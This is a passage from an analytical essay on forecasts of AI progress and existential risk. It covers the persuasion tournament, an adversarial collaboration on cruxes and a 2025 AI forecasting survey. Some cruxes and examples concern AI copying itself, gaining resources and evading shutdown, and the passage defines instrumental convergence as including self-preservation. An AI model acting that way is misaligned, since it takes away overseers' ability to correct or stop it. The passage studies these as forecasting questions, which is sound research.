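The groups were closer on when AI would become powerful. Both forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many expert fields, solve job-interview programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median date was 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. When the tournament ended in October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI, which the site defines more strictly, was 2040. Both groups expected such a system later than Metaculus users did, even though many of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

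Few AI experts answered some of these questions. Nine gave a date for the advanced system, and only five estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Those five gave a median of 25%, compared with 2.75% for the superforecasters, and Karger described this as one of the strongest disagreements outside the questions on risk. But Hadshar reports that when 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters.

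With five people, this could be chance or self-selection within the tournament. Participants were free to answer extra questions, and the experts who chose this one may have found explosive growth more believable than their colleagues did. News probably doesn't explain the fall, because ChatGPT came out during the survey period and should have raised estimates of AI's economic effects.

The wording of questions also changed the answers. In the same survey, about 36% of experts gave at least even odds that AGI would exist by 2070, but about 61% agreed with the statement that it would arise within 50 years. Among superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%. The survey defined AGI only for the first question, so some people may have assumed a less demanding definition for the second.

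### Four months of argument

In their first private forecasts, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The difference had halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Karger gave even this result little weight. Participants had influenced one another, so the usual tests of statistical significance, which assume independent answers, exaggerate its strength. Something in the news might also have reassured the experts, or the most worried ones may have dropped out. Karger thought the people who left would not have changed their views much, so he trusted the final estimates more than the changes.

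Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how much risk other people saw in AI.

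The second finding suggests that the most worried participants had a distorted picture of other people's opinions, perhaps because they mostly talked to people who agreed with them. The first is harder to interpret, because an unbiased person could also make ordinary near-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. Someone who fears AI because nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people has no reason to disagree with a sceptic about next year's test scores.

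The debate format probably made persuasion harder. Participants argued in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames, about dozens of questions at once. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the details had faded from memory. Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In one type of unproductive exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on extinction and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. But the format can't fully explain the lack of persuasion, because a later project with video calls and far more time per topic also produced little convergence.

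The superforecasters moved closer to agreement during the tournament. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their dates for the advanced AI system fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. Only nine experts gave a date, so one or two people could have caused the rise. The fall is more reliable because it comes from more than 30 superforecasters. They may have corrected one another's mistakes or adopted one another's assumptions.

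Shared assumptions could also affect the scores for predicting other people's answers. The participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of every risk, which the organisers thought might be an early sign of who is more accurate. But superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, which gave them an advantage in predicting each other's answers. They also gave low estimates, so high scores would be associated with low estimates whether or not those estimates were right.

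### The first scores

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) lists the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

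| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The same is probably true of a fifth question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The median forecasts were $65 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters, and in September 2024 Karger expected both to prove too low.

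The severity of the errors in the table depends on how closely the four results are related. If each percentage is the chance a group gave to at least as much progress as occurred, a well-calibrated group's percentages should average about 50%. If the four results were also independent, a calibrated group's average would be as low as the experts' about 4% of the time and as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time.

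The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on advances in language models. If we treat them as a single event, the chances rise to about 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters. The experts might then have been well calibrated and a little unlucky. This is less plausible for the superforecasters, but four related results can't rule it out.

The groups were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy on geopolitics, were not detectably more accurate than people selected for their knowledge of these subjects. But an overall score could easily hide an advantage on AI. If one group is better on only four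 of the 38 questions, its average advantage is about a tenth of its advantage on those four.

Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

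### Better information, or higher hopes for technology?

The experts' greater accuracy on AI seems to reflect selection on information. They followed the field closely and had noticed how fast it was moving, while outsiders with excellent general judgement had not. The climate questions make this explanation less certain.

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
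| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, tonnes per year | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and this time the experts were further off. The experts overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI as well as in these two technologies. If specialists generally expect too much of their technology, their forecasts would look accurate when progress was fast and inaccurate when it was slow, regardless of how much they knew.

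The climate results therefore weaken, but don't refute, the case that AI experts did better because they knew more. Hydrogen plants and carbon capture need expensive construction, while a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training another model, so knowledge of the field might be more useful for predicting AI progress than climate technology. The tournament also had fewer climate experts than AI experts, and only two climate questions to four on AI. The results do exclude the simple explanation that people who worry about AI exaggerate its near-term abilities, since the experts underestimated progress on the AI questions.

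### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about risk

The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, but so far they have not been able to. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of risk than the rest.

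This is consistent with the AI experts seeing more risk and doing better on the AI benchmarks, because the accuracy scores also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Someone's score could depend more on hydrogen price forecasts than on AI forecasts, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

A real relationship could also be too weak to detect in these data. With 169 people, a correlation needs to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose that forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about risk, and that scores on 38 questions are an imperfect measure of skill, with a correlation of only 0.4. If nothing else links the scores to those beliefs, the expected correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is below the threshold for significance.

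Participants who disagreed about the danger of AI mostly agreed about the near future. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. When two groups make the same forecast, its outcome can't show which group is more accurate.

Faster progress would not necessarily settle the disagreement about extinction either. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, while the AI experts put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.2% and 2%, respectively.

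The groups' forecasts differ more clearly on some questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%. The experts' figure is again the median of five people's forecasts.

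## Why concerned and sceptical groups stay apart

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring the two sides together, some readers blamed its format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and had too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, one subject and far more discussion. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

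Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

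### Who took part

The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, argued their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

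The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is. The sceptics had also already spent four months in a tournament that rewarded persuasion and still gave estimates below 1%. This second kind of selection may have excluded the most persuadable superforecasters.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent sceptical reading for the concerned group. Participants also argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks.

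### How far views moved

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was therefore 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The sceptics' rise is weak evidence that they were persuaded, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. The news seems to have moved the concerned group at least as much as the sceptics did.

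Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written. Most participants said they were satisfied with their opponents, but three of the 11 concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied.

This kind of stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations, though perhaps not to this degree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects usually run new studies together, whereas the AI participants had only arguments and each other's forecasts to learn from.

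### The search for cruxes

The organisers wanted to find cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated the chance of a yes and the existential risk if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the implied risk estimate if the answer was no.

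A good crux has to be both uncertain and important. Suppose someone's current risk estimate is r, the chance of a yes is p, and the estimate would become a after a yes and b after a no. The value of the question is

value of information = p × D(a, r) + (1 − p) × D(b, r)

where D(x, r) = x log(x/r) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − r)) measures how far the estimate moves. Logarithms make a change from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points, which matters when half the participants give tiny numbers. The organisers compared each result with the value of a perfect question, one that simply reveals whether the catastrophe happens.

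In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The question is only about 2% as useful to her as a perfect one, but it would still have ranked among the best cruxes for the concerned group.

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before the groups considered any of the questions, the median risk estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the sceptical group.

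| Event by 2030, unless stated | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI is responsible for solving a famous open maths problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
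| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |

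The groups had similar expectations about coding, and the sceptics expected more from AI in mathematics. They differed far more about dangerous behaviour, regulation and explosive growth. The highest forecast for explosive growth among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

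The question about AI evading shutdown had the largest expected effect on the gap between the groups, and was the best available crux for about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of a typical pair's gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 22.7. Most of that would come from a no, because several more years without such abilities would reassure the concerned participants. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but the sceptics thought a yes very unlikely.

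The growth question, which runs to 2070, had the highest value for the concerned group. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For concerned participants, these were alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, and for sceptics they were superforecasters. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable. But it means that each group learns of new evidence partly through people it already trusts, and these people differ between the groups.

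There is also a mathematical reason why near-term questions explain so little of the disagreement. Even a sceptic who is open to persuasion must expect to remain sceptical. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later holding an estimate above 1%, because that alone would put their present estimate above 0.1%.

The rankings of the cruxes are uncertain. When the concerned group spent an hour instead of ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters, its median estimate of the risk if the answer was yes fell from 37% to 17%. A yes now slightly lowered the group's risk estimate instead of raising it. Each side had 11 people, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could explain the order of many of the cruxes.

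### A crux that AI appears to have met

The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize Problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had checked all 17 million lines of the computer-readable proof by the next day.

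For a yes, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers had to judge that prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of the solution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The panel doesn't seem to have announced a ruling, but a yes looks likely. OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

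If the answer is yes, the sceptics' 20% forecast was better, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.81 for the concerned group's 10%. One question is very little evidence, and because its deadline is 2030, only a yes could have settled it by now. Still, that result fits poorly with the idea that people fear AI because they overrate what it can do.

According to the participants, the proof would hardly affect their disagreement. If the answer were yes, the median estimate would be 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, the same as at the end of the project. But the participants may have misjudged how they would react. In the same exercise, concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet within weeks several had lowered them because of political attention to AI.

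### What the participants thought divided them

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption.

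The two groups also made different assumptions about the default outcome. Sceptics tended to say that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, so they multiplied several small probabilities. A concerned participant under the alias Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. The concerned group thought that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplied the probabilities of those instead.

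Such chains can turn moderate disagreements into very large ones. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the total risk is 0.1%. If each has a 76% chance, the total is 25%. The two groups started near these totals, although the chances at each step in this example differ by only about a factor of three. This would also explain why no single crux closed much of the gap.

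The two groups had an underlying disagreement about evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group thought history offered poor guidance about machines more capable than people, except perhaps the history of large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species hundreds of thousands of years old, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on thriving beside something much smarter.

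The gap between the groups is smaller when the forecasts cover a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within 1,000 years, compared with 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over later centuries. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

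One reader, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, objected to the focus on extinction and estimated that extremely bad outcomes from AI were about five times as likely. This objection affects how to interpret the headline numbers, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptical group.

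### Studies of the two camps

Twenty-two people chosen for their opinions can't represent either camp. Research on the wider communities is more useful for describing each camp, though it also has selection problems.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They examined four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the same networks recruit people and decide what counts as knowledge, so moral commitments and factual claims strengthen each other. For example, someone convinced by a forum post may join the field through careers advice and go on to write forecasts that convince others.

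This is a plausible account of how self-selection works. But Ahmed and colleagues chose sites they considered central to the community, which probably overrepresents its most committed members. They also had no comparison group, and many academic fields recruit through their own journals, prizes and conferences too. The study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed or whether the field's forecasts are wrong.

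In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments. He surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety concepts. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from resources and self-preservation. The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk.

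Field takes this as a gap in "safety literacy", but scepticism could be the cause of the gap, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. His respondents had also agreed to answer questions about AI safety, so his sample probably included few experts who think it a waste of time. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about the topic gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else.

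The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether learning the arguments is enough to change people's minds. Its sceptics had studied them for a median of 80 hours and could restate them accurately, but hardly changed their views. Ignorance is a poor explanation for scepticism, at least among people who have already considered the arguments and rejected them.

Researchers seem to have studied sceptics and critics much less as a community. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorting their claims into definitions, facts, causes and values. It notes that the two sides stay divided although both want to avoid catastrophe and want AI to benefit humanity. However, one host chose the guests and presumably favoured prominent people with strong opinions, so the sample would leave out quiet researchers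 who rarely think about AI risk.

### Like-minded discussion

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion can make a group's views more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop put American high-school students into groups with either high or low racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues. Afterwards the two kinds of group were further apart. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found something similar in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in separate groups. Both sides' views became more extreme, even in anonymous answers, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

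Concerned and sceptical groups stay apart partly because a group leaning one way hears more arguments for that side, including some that are new to each member. Members may also shift their views to match or slightly exceed what the group seems to admire. Being persuaded by new arguments can be quite rational for each member, but it goes wrong when members forget how one-sided the arguments they heard have been.

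Something like this may happen on AI forums. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, wrote that he had spent so much time on the rationalist forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. This is one person's recollection, and it shows isolation rather than a shift in opinion. Nobody seems to have run a polarisation experiment on an AI community.

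The tournament comes closest to a proper test, because participants spent one stage in like-minded teams. But the fall in both groups' risk estimates also covers the later, mixed stages, so it doesn't isolate the like-minded stage. The adversarial collaboration isn't a proper test either, because it deliberately mixed the two groups.

### Dissenters who leave

Groups can also become more uniform by losing their dissenters, as in Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling. A 1951 experiment by Stanley Schachter provides evidence of the pressure that might push dissenters out. He placed paid actors in student discussion groups. Members first directed much of their conversation at the actor who kept disagreeing with the majority, then tended to rate him as less likeable and give him less desirable jobs. An actor who disagreed at first but later adopted the majority view mostly avoided this treatment.

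Departures over disagreements are easy to find in AI. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, and wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. When such people leave, a company's staff may become less worried about AI on average without anyone changing their mind. Effective altruists who doubt the importance of AI could similarly leave groups that talk about little else, making those groups more worried on average.

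Nobody appears to have measured either effect on forecasts, and the best-known departures are weak evidence. Company staff also leave for money, from exhaustion or to join a rival, and journalists tend to report only on those who complain publicly.

### Certainty at a distance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a different source of overconfidence in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built guidance systems knew about awkward test results and doubtful assumptions. People who were committed to the missile programmes but didn't do the technical work were more certain that the missiles were accurate. Outsiders who distrusted the enterprise or favoured a rival technology were the most uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty at a middle distance from the work the certainty trough.

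If the pattern holds for AI, investors, policy staff and keen forum readers would be surer about AI's future than the people training the models. Alienated critics would be very doubtful, yet some of them sound very certain that AGI is far off. The two are largely compatible, because MacKenzie was describing doubt about whether a technology works as claimed, and a critic can be confident in that doubt.

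This idea comes from outside the study of AI, and it hasn't always held when applied to other fields. In 2005 Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among climate modellers, found that some were too attached to their models to see the flaws, while atmospheric scientists who were less close to the models saw them clearly. The same could be true of AI developers. Researchers could check by asking developers, enthusiasts and critics for the same forecast and comparing the width of their ranges. Most surveys compare median dates, which measure how soon each group expects AI, not how sure it is.

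### What each camp says about the other

The sceptics' strongest argument is that the concerned community attracts people who already think in a certain way, then rewards them for it. One sceptic in the collaboration, under the alias Blake, wrote that the other side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Blake thinks its members find it much easier to imagine disasters than the many futures in which nothing terrible happens. Grants, jobs and status in AI safety depend partly on the danger being real. AI companies gain from the related belief that AI is about to transform the world, because investors pay more for such a technology.

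The collaboration gives this charge some support. Open Philanthropy funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants, and was to have its own researchers judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. These ties need not have biased anyone, but a sceptic could fairly ask for a more independent panel.

The concerned side replies that people also have incentives to dismiss the risks. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where assuming that little will change often works. Academics can lose standing by taking an idea from science fiction seriously, and companies have reasons to play down the dangers of what they sell. Raising the alarm can also involve sacrifice, as when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

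Money and knowledge don't determine people's views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of existential risk at about 50% and Yann LeCun's at 0%. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for work in the same field, and both held senior jobs at large technology companies for years.

Incentives are also a weak explanation for the gap in the adversarial collaboration. The organisers paid participants by the hour, regardless of what they forecast, and published their answers under aliases, so nobody could use a forecast to impress an employer or grant-maker. The estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. But a career can also shape what someone sincerely believes, which would affect even anonymous forecasts. To detect this, researchers would need to compare people's forecasts from before they took a job in AI safety, at an AI company or as a professional critic with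 their forecasts some years later.

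## Forecasts by people who expect AI very soon

The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045. Other people expect this within a few years. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Dan Williams, 2026) describes the beliefs, now common in AI safety and effective altruist circles, that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. If selection on optimism makes forecasts too early, the error should be largest among people who hold these beliefs.

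### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, surveyed people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It got 421 respondents through social media, its mailing list and its networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_ 2025) also advertised the survey to effective altruists.

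Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The survey defined HLMI as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. This leaves out physical work, so these dates aren't directly comparable with the 2047 forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results and found that most respondents were fairly junior. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

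| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning tasks, where 1 matches an expert's reference solution | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
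| Cybench: problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as the latest month times 12 | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents reasoned that companies were competing hard on that test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Their median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The survey had also given them an outdated starting point of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

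The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Before the announcement, even people who expected HLMI within a few years typically forecast less progress over the following year than AI made by the end of that month.

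More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of the 906 ranges, across seven questions, contained the answer. That is close to good calibration, and much better than the early Metaculus forecasts, whose ranges were far too narrow. However, all the ranges for a question depend on the same outcome, so there are at most seven independent tests. Respondents who chose to give ranges may also have been better forecasters than the rest.

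The forecasters did worst on revenue, where only 58% of their ranges contained the answer. The survey's baseline of $4.7bn included an old figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4bn. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $21.8bn from the correct baseline, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

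Respondents overestimated how much the public would come to worry about technology. This is the clearest error of the kind one would expect from a self-selected group. People who constantly think about AI, and mostly talk to others who do, may easily overestimate how soon everyone else will start thinking about it.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Digest scored all three as having happened, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each. But the weapons question was a judgement call. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the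 question unresolved. Without that question, the score is 0.14.

### Short timelines and longer ones

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The average accuracy score was −0.014 for people with shorter timelines and 0.059 for the others, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

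If people had short timelines because they exaggerate everything about AI, they should have been noticeably worse at forecasting these benchmarks. The result is evidence against a large bias in near-term forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about whether HLMI will arrive by 2030. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise fast and still have a long timeline, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, an AI entrepreneur who has argued that AGI is decades away.

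The comparison also covered a narrow range of opinion. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the "longer" group still expected it by 2040. Declared sceptics and the general public didn't take part, and they might have done better or worse.

The survey's partner, the AI Futures Project, is a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that accurate benchmark forecasts "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the same benchmarks just as well, so their accuracy supports 2035 as much as 2030.

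### Who chose the questions

AI Digest wrote up the survey with staff of the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI says the questions track the project's view of the future, in which AI automates AI research and progress then speeds up. Five of the questions asked about benchmarks related to AI research. People who hold this view follow such benchmarks closely, so the survey tested them on the subject they know best.

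Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous. But some of his colleagues competed under their names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The benchmark scores were public, which left little room for favouritism on those questions. Deciding which questions to ask was probably a bigger advantage.

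One-year forecasts also favour people who extend recent trends, whatever they believe about the longer run. Epoch AI found that some respondents went wrong on Cybench because they ignored the trend and reasoned from how hard the test seemed. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament checked whether their participants beat a simple trend line, but nobody seems to have checked this for the median respondent here. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* linked to copies of the questions on Metaculus and Manifold, so it should also be possible to compare its respondents with less strongly selected forecasters.

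### Forecasts for 2026

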